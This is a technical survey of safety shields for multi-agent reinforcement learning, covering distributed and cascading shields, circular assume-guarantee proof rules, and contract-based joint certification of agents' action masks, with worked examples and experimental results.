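A further theorem shows that if training finds the best policy for each agent, and that policy is the only best one, the resulting policies are Pareto optimal, meaning that nobody can change them without raising at least one agent's cost. This holds because, of the agents whose policies change, the one trained first depends only on agents whose policies stay the same. Its old policy was its only optimum, so its cost rises.

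Neither condition is easy to meet. Learning algorithms often fall short of the optimum when the number of episodes is limited, and there may be more than one optimum. A unit with two free inlets might do equally well with either, although its choice affects what its suppliers have to buy. Pareto optimality also doesn't guarantee a low total cost. Each agent minimizes only its own cost, so the car behind the leader is not rewarded for driving smoothly to help the cars behind it.

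### Results on the platoon and the plant

The experiments used discretized versions of both environments. The central shield for three cars took too long to compute, so Brorholt and colleagues reduced the maximum gap from 200 to 50 metres to make a comparison possible. The central shield then took 78 minutes to compute, and the distributed shield took 3 seconds. For the full 200-metre range, a single local shield took 6.5 seconds, and they reused it for all nine agents in a platoon of ten cars. In the plant, the distributed shield took less than a second, while a central one was infeasible to compute.

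They then compared three ways of learning. In central learning, one policy chooses a joint action for all the agents, with the distributed shield active. Cascading learning uses the same shield and the same total number of episodes, divided evenly among the agents. They also ran MAPPO, a widely used algorithm for multi-agent learning, without a shield but with penalties for unsafe states. To set the penalty, they started at 100 and doubled it until safety began to worsen, which gave 1,600 for the platoon and 25,600 for the plant.

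In the platoon, an agent's score is the sum of its distances to the car ahead over a 100-second episode. In the plant, the score is what the units pay external providers. Lower scores are better in both.

| Method | Platoon of ten cars | Chemical plant |
|---|---|---|
| Central learning with the distributed shield | slightly below 71,871 | 292 |
| Cascading learning with the distributed shield | 26,435 (best) | 172 (best) |
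| MAPPO without a shield | 16,854 (best) | 291 (best) |

Random driving in the platoon received an average penalty of 71,871. If each agent records its gap once a second, the average gap was about 80 metres, compared with 29 for cascading learning and 19 for the best MAPPO policy.

The comparison between central and cascading learning is the most informative because both used the same learning method and the same shield. Central learning was barely better than random driving and did not improve with more training, probably because nine cars with three actions each have 19,683 joint actions. The shield kept the cars safe in both cases, so cascading learning's lower cost came from training one agent at a time.

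MAPPO's best platoon policy achieved a lower cost than cascading learning, but it did so by driving very close to the car ahead, at the risk of a crash. Its results also varied widely between runs, and penalties often pushed the cost above 100,000 even at the end of training. More training generally made the cars safer, but a significant share of episodes still ended in violations, while the shielded agents had none in evaluation.

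In the plant, the agents trained by cascading learning were safe and had lower costs than MAPPO's agents, while central learning with the same shield had about the same cost as MAPPO. MAPPO had no shield, but it also used a different learning method and, in the platoon, ran with its default settings, so the comparison cannot show how much of the difference is due to the shield.

### What has followed since 2024

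The original experiments relied on discretized states. *Uppaal Coshy* (Brorholt, Høeg-Petersen and colleagues, 2025) presented a tool that computes shields for systems with continuous states, such as speeds and volumes. The tool divides the state space into cells and solves a safety game on them. It uses simulations to estimate which cells an action can lead to, so it may miss a rare outcome. It stores the finished shield compactly as a decision tree.

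*Personal Website of Astrid Horn Brorholt* describes a 2026 method for incomplete models, where engineers know which moves are possible but not how likely they are. As the agent explores, the method estimates these probabilities and recomputes the shield, which can start out cautious and become more permissive as the estimates improve. The shield limits the probability of harm but does not rule it out.

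The 2024 local shields also have no memory, because each mask depends only on the agent's current observation. *Generating Local Shields for Decentralised Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Yang and Yoshida, 2026) adds memory. In one example, two agents that see nothing must reach their targets without colliding. Their observations never change, so a shield without memory cannot guide them, but a shield that tracks the steps taken can lead them through a safe sequence of moves.

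Yang and Yoshida also tested three agents that moved at random on a 4 × 4 grid with nine obstacles. Collisions occurred in 96.9% of runs without a shield and in none with one. But when the agents could see only one cell in each direction, the more permissive of the two shields ran out of actions it could certify as safe in 41.4% of runs. With a view of two cells, this fell to 2.2%. Yang and Yoshida derive the local shields from a machine that tracks the possible states of the whole system, so their method lacks the main advantage of the 2024 method, which avoids analysing the whole system at once.

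Adalat and colleagues address the two main restrictions of the ordered rule. Their joint certification lets agents rely on each other without any order, and a program searches for the obligations. Their version of the platoon is much smaller, with three cars and gaps of less than 20. The search covered 12,001 candidate contracts and certified 22 as safe. Only one of the 22 contained obligations stricter than the global property.

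## When is it sound for components to rely on each other in a circle?

The ordered rule avoids circles because each agent may assume only the guarantees of earlier agents. But some components need each other. *Formal Verification of McMillan's Compositional Assume-Guarantee Rule* (Rushby, 2001) gives the example of the Time-Triggered Architecture, a design for fault-tolerant real-time systems. Its computers can synchronize their clocks only if they agree on which of them belong to the group, and they can agree on that only if their clocks are synchronized.

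The obvious rule for two such components, C₁ and C₂ with guarantees g₁ and g₂, is:

From ⟨g₂⟩ C₁ ⟨g₁⟩ and ⟨g₁⟩ C₂ ⟨g₂⟩, conclude ⟨true⟩ C₁ ∥ C₂ ⟨g₁ ∧ g₂⟩

This rule is unsound, meaning both premises can be true while the conclusion is false. Whether this happens depends on what the guarantees say and on how quickly each component reacts to the other.

### Three small systems

In each of these systems, component 1 controls a value c and component 2 controls a value d. Each value is 0 or 1, and its subscript gives the step.

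In the first system, each component copies the value that the other had one step earlier, and both start at 0:

c₀ = d₀ = 0, cₜ₊₁ = dₜ, dₜ₊₁ = cₜ

Component 1 guarantees that c is always 0, assuming that d is always 0, and component 2 guarantees that d is always 0, assuming that c is. Induction over time proves that both are always 0 here. Both are 0 at step 0, and if both are 0 at step t, each component copies a 0, so both are 0 at step t+1. Each guarantee at step t+1 depends on the other only at step t, so the chain of dependence ends at step 0. If c started at 1 instead, the components would pass the 1 back and forth forever.

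The second system has no delay. Component 1 guarantees cₜ = 0 whenever dₜ = 0, component 2 guarantees dₜ = 0 whenever cₜ = 0, and both are otherwise free. The premises are true again, since if d is always 0, so is c, and vice versa. But both values may be 1 in every step, or both may start at 0 and change to 1 together. Neither component breaks its guarantee in these cases, because each value is 1 only in steps where the other is also 1. Induction fails because c at step t depends on d at step t, which depends on c at step t.

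The third system comes from Rushby. Component 1 waits until d = 1 and then sets c to 1, component 2 waits until c = 1 and then sets d to 1, and both values start at 0. Each component guarantees that its value is eventually 1, assuming that the other's is. Both wait forever, so neither guarantee is met. This system has a delay, so a delay is not enough to make circular reliance sound. Because "eventually 1" is a liveness property, there is never a first step at which the guarantee fails, so induction over steps does not work. Abadi and Lamport (1995), in *Conjoining Specifications*, call such failures "sins of omission". They also point out that the copying components of the first system fail in the same way if "always 0" is replaced by "eventually 1".

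A circle is therefore sound when the guarantees are safety properties and each guarantee holds at least one step longer than its assumption. Liveness guarantees need a further argument that puts the dependencies in order. Rushby explains that the Time-Triggered Architecture has such an order, in which clock synchronization in round t depends on group membership in round t−1, which depends on synchronization in round t−2, and so on.

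### The composition theorem

*Proofs of Networks of Processes* (Misra and Chandy, 1981) specifies each process in a message-passing network by a pair of assertions, much like the precondition and postcondition of a sequential program. According to Abadi and Lamport, its theorem was the first they knew of that could handle circular reliance for safety properties. *Proving safety and liveness of communicating processes with examples* (Misra, Chandy and Smith, 1982) uses induction on the number of messages for safety, and arguments similar to proofs that a program terminates for liveness.

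Abadi and Lamport's theorem is more general and does not depend on messages. It needs two definitions:

- a ▷ g means that g holds at least one step longer than a. For every n ≥ 0, if a holds for the first n states of a run, g holds for the first n+1, and if a holds for the whole run, so does g. A liveness property counts as holding for a finite run if some continuation satisfies it.
- cl(f), the closure of f, is the strongest safety property that follows from f. The closure of "always 0" is "always 0" itself. The closure of "eventually 1" is "true", because every finite run can continue with a 1.

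Suppose n components have assumptions a₁ to aₙ and guarantees g₁ to gₙ, and the whole system should guarantee g under an assumption a about the outside world. The theorem has three conditions:

1. cl(a) ∧ cl(g₁) ∧ … ∧ cl(gₙ) → aᵢ, for every i
2. cl(a)₊ ∧ cl(g₁) ∧ … ∧ cl(gₙ) → cl(g)
3. a ∧ g₁ ∧ … ∧ gₙ → g

If the conditions hold, then (a₁ ▷ g₁) ∧ … ∧ (aₙ ▷ gₙ) → (a ▷ g). In condition 2, cl(a)₊ includes runs that satisfy cl(a) and runs in which the relevant variables stop changing once cl(a) fails. This ensures that g holds for one step longer than a.

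For safety guarantees and a system with no external environment, the proof is by contradiction. Suppose some guarantee fails, and let t be the first step at which this happens. All the guarantees held before step t, so by condition 1 all the assumptions did too. Each guarantee must then hold for one more step, so none can fail at step t.

The theorem applies only to the first small system. The other two fail its requirements for different reasons. The second system satisfies the conditions, but each component keeps its guarantee only as long as its assumption holds, and the theorem needs it to do so for one step longer. In the third, condition 1 fails because the closures of both guarantees are "true", which does not imply that d is eventually 1.

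An implication a → g is a weaker specification than a ▷ g, because it also allows runs in which the component breaks its guarantee first and the environment breaks the assumption later. Abadi and Lamport argue that this extra freedom is useless, since a component cannot predict what its environment will do. However, a component may be able to force the environment to break the assumption, as Bloem and colleagues' system does by never granting a request. That system satisfies the implication but not a ▷ g, because it misses the first grant before the environment has broken the assumption.

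The theorem helps with a real circle in a program that computes a greatest common divisor. One process subtracts b from a whenever a > b, and another subtracts a from b whenever b > a. Abadi and Lamport refine the first process so that it copies b and then subtracts the copy, and refine the second in the same way. The first process is now correct only if b does not change between the two actions. This holds if the second process works properly, but the second depends on the first in the same way. A corollary of the theorem lets an engineer check each refined process separately, using only the simple fact it needs about the other.

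Circular reliance needs extra care when components can move simultaneously. In many models only one component acts at a time, so no step can break both an assumption about one component and the guarantee of another. "As long as" and "one step longer" then mean the same, and even the second small system is harmless, because whichever component changed its 0 to a 1 first would break its own guarantee. Abadi and Lamport found that a proof has to state this condition explicitly. For example, two queues of length N in series should behave like one queue of length 2N+1, with the channel between them holding the extra item. In a model where components take turns, proving this requires the added assumption that the outputs of different components never change in the same step.

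### How liveness can be put in order

The restriction to safety excludes useful circles. *Circular Compositional Reasoning about Liveness* (McMillan, 1999) extends the induction to some of them. The guarantees g₁ and g₂ are now formulas that are true or false at each step, and g₂ ▷ g₁ means that g₁ is true at step t if g₂ was true at every earlier step. In temporal logic this is ¬(g₂ U ¬g₁), where p U q means that q eventually holds and p holds at every step before that. For two components, the rule is:

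From C₁ ⊨ g₂ ▷ g₁ and C₂ ⊨ g₁ ▷ g₂, conclude C₁ ∥ C₂ ⊨ G(g₁ ∧ g₂)

The formulas may contain "eventually". For example, g₁ may be "if an instruction is waiting now, it eventually finishes". The requirement that g₁ always holds is a liveness property, but if violated, it still has a first point of failure, the earliest step at which an instruction is waiting that will never finish. The induction is over these steps. Rushby verified the rule's soundness with a proof assistant, a program that checks every step of a proof.

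The rule does not apply to the third small system. There are no steps before step 0, so component 1 would have to ensure that c is eventually 1 without assuming anything, and it can't. The packet exchange has a starting point because one packet is sent without waiting, and each later packet depends only on the one before it.

McMillan's example is Tomasulo's algorithm, which lets a processor execute instructions as soon as their inputs are ready instead of in program order. An instruction gets its inputs only if the instructions that produce them finish, and those finish only if they get their own inputs. This circular reasoning is sound because each instruction enters the processor at least one time unit after the instructions that produce its inputs.

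In McMillan's tool, the engineer draws these dependencies as a graph and marks the ones that refer only to earlier steps. Every cycle must contain at least one marked dependency, but the others may refer to the same step. For Tomasulo's algorithm, this reduced the proof to five small checks with at most 20 state variables each. Together they took 3.2 seconds on a 1999 computer and proved the result for any number of registers, waiting instructions and execution units. The proof also needed fairness assumptions about the arbiters, the parts of the processor that choose between competing requests.

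### Why these rules miss some sound circles

An engineer would like a circular rule to apply wherever the conclusion is true. *Compositional Circular Assume-Guarantee Rules Cannot Be Sound and Complete* (Maier, 2003) proves that this is impossible for rules that keep the components apart. The exact conditions are:

- Circular: the premises alone do not entail the conclusion, so the rule needs a side condition, such as a required delay. In addition, no premise may guarantee something that the conclusion takes as given.
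- Compositional: no premise mentions both components together, and the side condition combines a fixed, finite number of tests, each on a single component and each with finitely many possible results.
- Complete: the side condition is true whenever the premises and the conclusion are.
- Rich enough: the systems and properties include an infinite family in which any two different members have the same combination, which itself belongs to the family. Sets of runs over two or more actions always contain such a family.

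The proof idea can be illustrated with components that must agree on every action. Component Dᵢ either waits forever or waits exactly i steps and then switches to "go" for good. Two components with different switching times never agree on "go", so together they only wait. Two components with the same switching time may switch together. If both guarantees are "never go", both premises are trivially true, because each component is assumed to be in a system that never goes. The conclusion is true exactly when the switching times differ.

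A compositional side condition tests the two components separately. Applying r yes/no tests to a component gives at most 2ʳ patterns of results, but there are infinitely many switching times, so two different components, say D₃ and D₈, must give the same results. The side condition then cannot distinguish D₃ with D₈, which it should accept, from D₈ with D₈, which it should reject. The rule is unsound if the condition accepts both pairs and incomplete if it rejects both.

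Namjoshi and Trefler (2010; shorter version 2000) show in *On the Completeness of Compositional Reasoning Methods* that McMillan's rule can fail to prove a true property even of a simple program. In their example, two processes juggle four tokens. Process 1 has a left hand l₁ and a right hand r₁, and process 2 has l₂ and r₂. At each step, l₁ takes the value of r₂, r₁ that of l₁, l₂ that of r₁, and r₂ that of l₂. All four start as true, so they stay true. But the rule can't prove this when the goal covers only l₁ and l₂, because l₁ takes its next value from r₂, which the guarantees don't constrain.

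Their solution is to add auxiliary assertions h₁ and h₂, which are not part of the goal but help the induction along:

From C₁ ⊨ (h₂ ∧ g₂) ▷ ((h₂ → g₁) ∧ h₁) and C₂ ⊨ (h₁ ∧ g₁) ▷ ((h₁ → g₂) ∧ h₂), conclude C₁ ∥ C₂ ⊨ G(g₁ ∧ g₂)

For the jugglers, h₁ is r₁ and h₂ is r₂. Mathematicians likewise strengthen a statement to make its induction easier. Namjoshi and Trefler prove that this rule is sound and complete. They also prove that the auxiliary assertions need to mention only variables that the components share, provided that any outside assumption also mentions only those variables.

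This is consistent with the 2003 theorem because "complete" has a different meaning here. Namjoshi and Trefler's rule is complete in the sense that suitable auxiliary assertions always exist, but someone has to find them. In their proof, h₁ describes everything that component 1 may do at its interface, and this description could be almost as complicated as the component itself. Maier shows that every sound compositional circular rule that is complete in Namjoshi and Trefler's sense needs auxiliary assertions.

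Namjoshi and Trefler also show how to turn a proof with their rule into a proof without a circle. The second component relies on a single intermediate statement about the first, which requires no assumption in return. But this statement is the conditional guarantee (h₂ ∧ g₂) ▷ ((h₂ → g₁) ∧ h₁), so the induction over time remains. In principle, a designer could apply the same method to the ordered rule by having the first agent guarantee to keep its obligation one step longer than the second agent keeps its own.

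### Finding the assumptions automatically

Abd Elkader, Grumberg and colleagues (2015), in *Automated Circular Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, developed a program that searches for such assertions. Abd Elkader (2016) describes it in a thesis of the same title as, to the best of their knowledge, the first full automation of circular reasoning. The program proves a safety property P of two finite components with this rule:

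From C₁ ⊨ g₂ ▷ g₁, C₂ ⊨ g₁ ▷ g₂ and g₁ ∥ g₂ ⊨ P, conclude C₁ ∥ C₂ ⊨ P

Here g₁ and g₂ are small machines that stand in for the components. The engineer supplies only C₁, C₂ and P, and the program works as follows:

1. A constraint solver proposes a pair g₁, g₂ with as few states in total as the constraints found so far allow.
2. A model checker tests the three premises. If they all hold, P is proved.
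3. If a premise fails, the checker returns a sequence of actions as a counterexample. If the real system can turn it into a violation of P, the program reports the error.
4. Otherwise, the program adds a constraint that rules out this counterexample and returns to step 1.

The constraints have to link the two machines. Suppose the first premise fails because C₁ can perform a sequence σ followed by an action x, g₂ allows σ, and g₁ does not allow σx. The next proposal must then either remove σ from g₂ or add σx to g₁. Each choice affects the other premises, so the program cannot compute the machines one at a time. The search always ends, and if P holds, it returns the smallest pair that satisfies the premises.

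The two machines together had fewer states in every example than the single assumption learned by an established method that uses a non-circular rule. The circular method was also significantly faster on larger examples. Abd Elkader attributes the smaller size to the circle, because g₂ has to cover only what C₂ can do together with C₁, while the assumption in a non-circular rule must cover everything that C₂ can do. *Automated circular assume-guarantee reasoning with N-way decomposition and alphabet refinement* (Abd Elkader, Grumberg and colleagues) presents a later version that handles more than two components.

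### What changes when the components are shields

All of these rules apply to finished components. Shields still have to be computed, so the circle affects what they turn out to be.

The safe case resembles the first small system. Suppose that whenever all obligations hold in the current state, each agent has actions that preserve its own obligation in the next state, whatever the others do in this step. Each shield can then rely on the others' obligations up to the present, and the agents need no order. Two production units that supply each other could work this way, although the ordered rule cannot handle them. If both tanks are non-empty at the start of a step and each holds enough for that step's deliveries, both can keep from running dry.

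Shielded agents usually move simultaneously, though, and safety often depends on the combination of their current actions. In the 0/1 game, only (1,1) is unsafe. Suppose both agents have the obligation "never (1,1)", and the designer computes agent 1's shield under the assumption that this obligation holds in the current step. The shield then allows action 1, because the assumption rules out agent 2 playing 1 at the same time. Agent 2's shield allows 1 for the same reason, so the agents can reach (1,1). This is the same problem as in the second small system. Each shield is correct under its assumption, but the assumption already includes what the shield was supposed to ensure.

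One sound approach is McMillan's rule, which lets a guarantee depend on another at the same step as long as these same-step dependencies do not form a circle. The contract in which agent 2 commits to 0 has this form, because agent 1 relies on agent 2's current action and agent 2 relies on nothing. The other approach is to check the whole action rectangle, which is every combination of actions that the local masks allow. From every state where all obligations hold, each combination must lead to a state where they all hold again. If the obligations also hold in the starting state, induction over time works as in the first small system, and the agents need no order within a step.

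Auxiliary assertions are also used differently in synthesis. The jugglers' program is already finished, so the engineer has to discover that "r₁ is always true" holds of it. A designer synthesizing shields can instead impose such a statement as an extra obligation, as Brorholt and colleagues did when they required that no unit in the chemical plant run empty.

Finally, a shield must not meet its obligations by blocking every action. A component that stops violates no safety property. Namjoshi and Trefler exclude systems that can get stuck, but a designer of shields has to ensure that every agent has a permitted action in every state the group can reach. If an agent has no permitted action in some state, the others' shields must keep the group out of that state, which may remove their own last permitted action in another state. The designer has to repeat the check for all agents together until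 nothing changes.

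## How can mutually dependent shields be certified together?

Adalat and colleagues turned the joint check of all the agents' masks into an algorithm. It takes a finite model of the environment, a global safety formula Φ and a candidate contract. It either rejects the contract or returns a mask for each agent in every state the group can reach.

### From obligations to automata

Each agent i has a local vocabulary, a list of the facts that its obligation φᵢ may mention. In the 0/1 game, agent 2's vocabulary contains its own choice p₂. Obligations combine such facts with "and", "or", "next" and "weak until", and "not" may apply only to single facts. "Always p", written G p, is short for "p weak until false", so the language includes rules such as G(p₂ = 0). The language has no "eventually", so every obligation is a safety property. An agent can commit to never leaving its post, but it can't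 commit to reaching it.

The algorithm translates each obligation into a safety automaton, a state machine that reads the facts step by step. The automaton enters a bad state as soon as no continuation of the run could still satisfy φᵢ, and it never leaves the bad states. G(p₂ = 0) needs only two states, "kept" and "broken". The obligation "true" needs only one state, which is not bad. A rule that a closed valve must stay closed for two more seconds needs a few extra states to count the seconds.

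### The product and its winning region

The algorithm then combines the environment and all the automata into a single product. A state of this product has the form x = (s, q₁, …, qₙ), where s is the state of the environment and qᵢ is the state of agent i's automaton. Post(x, a) is the set of all product states that follow x with probability above zero when the agents take the joint action a.

Let W be a set of product states. An action rectangle R, with at least one action in each mask, is closed for W at x if Post(x, a) lies inside W for every joint action a in R. The predecessor operator T keeps the states where the agents have such a rectangle:

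T(W) = {x : no automaton is in a bad state at x, and some rectangle at x is closed for W}

As in the ordinary safety game, the algorithm starts with W₀, the set of all product states, and computes Wₖ₊₁ = T(Wₖ) until the set stops changing. The remaining set is the greatest fixed point of T, the largest W with T(W) = W. Adalat and colleagues call it the rectangular winning region, or Win for short.

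A contract is certified if it meets two conditions:

1. The obligations φ₁ to φₙ together imply Φ.
2. The initial product state lies in Win.

The second condition ensures that the agents can meet their obligations. In each state of Win, the algorithm picks one closed rectangle, and agent i's mask is the i-th factor of that rectangle. If a state has several closed rectangles, the algorithm picks the one whose masks contain the most actions in total. It breaks ties by choosing the rectangle with the most joint actions, then by a fixed order of the actions. Every closed rectangle is equally safe, so this choice affects only what the agents can learn.

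Applying T only requires checking single joint actions, because each one is a rectangle with one action in each mask. A state therefore survives a round exactly if at least one joint action is sure to lead back into the remaining set. A central shield uses the same test, so Win is the winning region of a central shield for the requirement φ₁ ∧ … ∧ φₙ. The restriction to rectangles does not affect which contracts pass, only how the algorithm later picks the masks.

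### The calculation for the 0/1 game

In the 0/1 game, only the joint action (1,1) is unsafe and the team earns most with (1,0). Obligations refer to facts about states, so the state has to record the agents' latest choices. Let 10 be the state after agent 1 chose 1 and agent 2 chose 0, and let the game start in 00. The requirement Φ is "never 11". For the contract in which agent 2 always plays 0, the certification runs as follows:

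1. The obligations are φ₁ = true and φ₂ = G(p₂ = 0). If p₂ is always 0, the state 11 never occurs, so the first condition holds.
2. There are four environment states, one state in agent 1's automaton and two in agent 2's, so the product has 4 × 1 × 2 = 8 states. It starts in (00, kept).
3. The first round removes the four states in which agent 2's automaton is in "broken".
4. In the second round, any joint action with p₂ = 0 leads to (00, kept) or (10, kept), and both are still in the set. Any joint action with p₂ = 1 leads to "broken". The closed rectangles are therefore {0}×{0}, {1}×{0} and {0,1}×{0} in each of the four states. The round removes nothing, so these four states are Win.
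5. The initial state is in Win, so the contract is certified. The largest closed rectangle is {0,1}×{0}, which gives agent 1 the mask {0,1} and agent 2 the mask {0}.

These masks allow (1,0), so the team can earn its best reward.

This contract is not circular, since agent 2 does not rely on agent 1. A circular contract might, for example, give both agents the obligation "never 11", which does not keep them safe if the designer builds their shields separately. The joint computation avoids this problem. The rectangle {0,1}×{0,1} contains (1,1), so it is not closed, and the largest closed rectangles are {0,1}×{0} and {0}×{0,1}. They are the same size, so the fixed order of the actions decides between them. The masks are safe either way, but only {0,1}×{0} lets the team play (1,0).

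### Why the circle is sound

Adalat and colleagues prove by induction over time that agents under a certified contract never leave Win. The run starts in Win by the second condition. Suppose it is in Win at step t. Each agent chooses from its own mask, so the joint action lies in the rectangle the algorithm picked for this state. That rectangle is closed for Win, so every possible next state is also in Win.

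No state in Win contains a bad automaton state, so every agent meets its obligation for the whole run. By the first condition, the run therefore satisfies Φ.

The proof shows that if all the agents' obligations hold at the current step, they all hold at the next, like the induction for components that react with a delay. It never derives agent 1's obligation from agent 2's, or the reverse. Each agent also always has a permitted action, because every mask in a closed rectangle contains at least one.

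The proof also requires every agent to obey its mask. If agent 2's shield failed in the 0/1 game, agent 1 would still be allowed to play 1, and nothing would prevent (1,1). A cautious mask would still be safe after such a failure, because it allows only actions that are safe whatever the other agent does.

### When an agent can work out its own mask

The masks depend on the product state, which includes parts of the environment and other agents' automata that an agent may not see. Adalat and colleagues therefore require local mask identifiability, which means that an agent must be able to compute its mask from the name of the active contract and its own observation history. It doesn't need to know the other agents' masks. In the 0/1 game the masks never change, so the name of the contract is enough.

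A contract can pass both certification conditions and still be unusable without communication, because identifiability is not one of them. *Shield Decomposition for Safe Reinforcement Learning in General Partially Observable Multi-Agent Environments* (Melcer, Amato and Tripakis, 2024) gives an example in which two agents each choose between actions a and b. They must choose the same action in one state and different actions in another, but only agent 1 can tell the two states apart.

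If agent 1 commits to a, agent 2 must choose a in the first state and b in the second, but it cannot tell which state it is in. If agent 2 commits to a, agent 1 can adapt its own choice. Either commitment would pass certification because a central controller could keep it while meeting the global requirement, but only agent 2's commitment gives masks that both agents can compute.

### How the search finds contracts

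The designer does not have to write the contract by hand. A program builds a finite list of candidates from the local vocabularies, up to a limit on the depth of the formulas, and goes through the list:

1. It skips the candidate if the obligations do not imply Φ.
2. It builds the automata and the product, and computes Win.
3. If every possible starting state lies in Win, it derives the masks and adds the contract to a library.

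If the library is empty at the end, the program reports failure. All of this happens before the agents start to learn.

The experiments limited formulas to depth 2, counting a single fact as depth 1, so even "always p" reached the limit. The search also left out "weak until" in all six environments, so it could find only contracts with simple temporal structure.

Much of the coordination is instead built into the facts, which a person had to think of and program. The vocabulary for trains on a single track includes "train i gives way to train j", and the one for warehouse robots includes a fact that is false whenever an empty robot keeps blocking one that carries a requested shelf. As with the list of guards that led to Peterson's protocol, the search selects and combines parts of a solution that its designers had already prepared.

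### Why a stricter contract can be the better one

The program keeps every certified contract because the most permissive one may not lead to the highest reward. For example, in the Level-Based Foraging test environment, two agents move on a 5 × 5 grid with one food item that they can only lift together. The safety requirement is that no attempt to load the food ever fails.

Suppose both agents stand next to the food. Loading succeeds if both do it and fails if only one does. A closed rectangle can therefore contain either the single joint action in which both load, or up to 25 combinations of the five other actions. The algorithm selects for size, so it chooses the second rectangle, which never lets the agents collect the food. An additional obligation to load when both are in place would remove the large rectangle and leave the useful one. The candidate obligations for this environment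 include following a protocol for joint loading.

### Picking a contract during training

The agents find out which contract yields the highest return by trying them. Adalat and colleagues treat this as a multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler must choose among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each certified contract is a machine, and one pull means training under that contract for a block of episodes and recording the average return.

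Payouts change over time because the agents keep learning, so the method gives old results less weight. After each block it multiplies all the stored counts and sums by a discount factor, which was 0.95 in the experiments. A result thus loses half its weight after about 14 blocks. Once every contract has had a turn, the method picks the contract C with the highest value of

μ_C + β √(log(1 + N) / N_C)

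Here μ_C is the discounted average return under C, N_C is the discounted number of blocks with C, and N is the sum of these numbers over all contracts, or 1 if that sum is less than 1. The second term is large for contracts with few recent trials, and β sets its weight. In Level-Based Foraging, Adalat and colleagues set β to 0 so that the agents would not keep returning to safe contracts with low rewards.

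Blocks lasted five or ten episodes. The search certified 390 contracts for Level-Based Foraging, more than for any other environment. Episodes there have at most 25 steps, so trying each contract for one five-episode block would take at most 390 × 5 × 25 = 48,750 steps, or about 5% of a million-step training run.

The agents may switch contracts only between episodes, because a state reached mid-episode may be in one contract's winning region but outside another's. Every episode starts from a certified initial state and uses a single contract, so the soundness proof applies to each episode separately and all of training is safe.

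The agents do need to communicate at these boundaries, to agree on the next contract and to add up their returns. Safety depends on both agents using the same contract. In the 0/1 game, if agent 1 used the contract in which agent 2 commits to 0, while agent 2 used the one in which agent 1 commits to 0, both would have the mask {0,1} and could play the unsafe joint action (1,1). A lost message at the start of an episode would be enough to cause this, unless the agents wait for confirmation before they begin.

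### When the library contains the best safe policy

Let π* be the joint policy with the highest expected return among all safe ones, and suppose it picks a fixed joint action in each state. Adalat and colleagues prove that if some certified contract in the library allows every action π* takes in the states it can reach, the best expected return available under the library equals that of π*. This holds because every policy that a certified contract allows is safe, so none can have a higher expected return than π*, and one of the contracts allows π* itself.

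In the 0/1 game, π* always plays (1,0), so a library with the contract "agent 2 always plays 0" meets the condition. If the library contains only the mirror-image contract, "agent 1 always plays 0", it fails the condition and the team never earns its best reward. The vocabulary also matters, because if the only available fact were "both agents chose 1", no obligation could express agent 2's commitment to play 0.

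Adalat and colleagues point out that a sufficiently rich language contains a contract whose masks allow only π*'s action in each reachable state. The condition can therefore be met in principle, but a designer who could recognize that contract in advance would already know the best policy. The theorem also does not guarantee that the bandit will settle on the right contract, or that the agents will learn π* under it.

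### Results in six environments

The evaluation compared 15 algorithm variants. Eight had no shield, and three of these used penalties or constraints to discourage violations. Five combined standard learning algorithms with ordinary shields, and two used contracts. Each variant ran three times in each environment it applied to, with a million steps per run.

In Connector, agents draw paths to their targets and must keep each other's reserved routes clear. In Flatland, two trains share a single track and must not deadlock. The counts below come from the search for contracts. "Stricter" refers to contracts in the final library that require more than the global formula. The last column shows whether a cautious shield existed for that formula.

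| Environment | Size | Candidates | Certified | Stricter | Cautious shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car platoon | 2 learning cars, gaps below 20 | 12,001 | 22 | 1 | yes |
| Connector | 2 agents, 5 × 5 grid | 4,097 | 81 | 1 | no |
| Flatland | 2 trains, 7 × 3 grid | 4,097 | 337 | 2 | yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | 2 agents, 5 × 5 grid | 4,097 | 390 | 1 | yes |
| Pressure Plate | 3 agents, 7 × 4 grid | 2 | 1 | 1 | no |
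| Warehouse | 2 robots, 3 shelf columns | 1,369 | 16 | 0 | no |

Pressure Plate is the clearest case of agents that need each other. Two holders open doors by standing on plates while a runner crosses to a goal. Until it reaches the goal, a runner in or behind a doorway must always have a way back. The certified contract requires each holder not to leave its plate before then, and the runner to keep its way back open. Without the holders' obligations, no shield for the runner can guarantee a way back, so Adalat and colleagues gave the ordinary shielded agents a substitute rule that keeps the runner out of both doorways, which makes the goal unreachable. The search had only two candidates, so this result shows the value of the contract but is little evidence of how well the search works.

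In the warehouse, contracts produced usable masks where cautious shields did not exist. This improvement came from checking each robot's mask against the other's, instead of against every action the other robot could take. It cannot have come from additional commitments, because no contract in the library was stricter than the global formula.

Wherever a cautious shield existed, agents with contracts earned more reward than those with ordinary shields. Their reward approached that of a single learner that controls all the agents under a central shield. The evidence is limited because three runs per variant leave wide margins of error and five of the six environments have only two learning agents.

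Contracts added no noticeable training time. In the four environments where both versions ran, independent agents trained with the policy-gradient method PPO took 0.73 to 1.04 hours with contracts and 0.77 to 1.06 hours with ordinary shields. These figures exclude the time needed to build the library, the step most likely to require too much computation.

For each candidate that passes the first condition, the program solves a game on the product of the environment's full state space and the automata. The search may therefore repeat a computation as large as central synthesis thousands of times. Brorholt and colleagues' ordered method avoids this by giving each agent its own small model, and it handled a platoon of ten cars. Joint certification needs no order, but so far it has worked only in environments small enough for a central shield.

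### Would splitting a central shield do just as well?

Certification takes as much computation as computing a central shield, so a designer could also compute the central shield and split it with Melcer and colleagues' 2022 procedure. For each state of the central shield and each observation, the procedure separately enlarges a safe joint action one agent at a time.

In the 0/1 game, the result depends on the first joint action and, in one case, on which agent comes first.

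| First joint action | Agent considered first | Masks of agents 1 and 2 | Is (1,0) allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,0) | either | {0,1} and {0} | yes |
| (0,0) | agent 1 | {0,1} and {0} | yes |
| (0,0) | agent 2 | {0} and {0,1} | no |
| (0,1) | either | {0} and {0,1} | no |

In the first row, adding 0 to agent 1's mask creates the combination (0,0), which is safe, so the procedure accepts it. Adding 1 to agent 2's mask would create (1,1), so the procedure rejects it. The 2022 method can therefore find exactly the masks that the contract produces. Adalat and colleagues' example shows that cautious masks lose the best joint action, but not that a contract is the only way to recover it.

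Melcer and colleagues' procedure should also return local shields in the three environments without a cautious shield, provided the agents share the observations it needs. Adalat and colleagues trained a learner behind a central shield in all three, so the procedure would have a shield to split. It does not require an action to be safe against everything the other agents might do, and it always leaves each agent at least one action. None of the 15 variants used this procedure, so the experiments do not show how much contracts improve on it.

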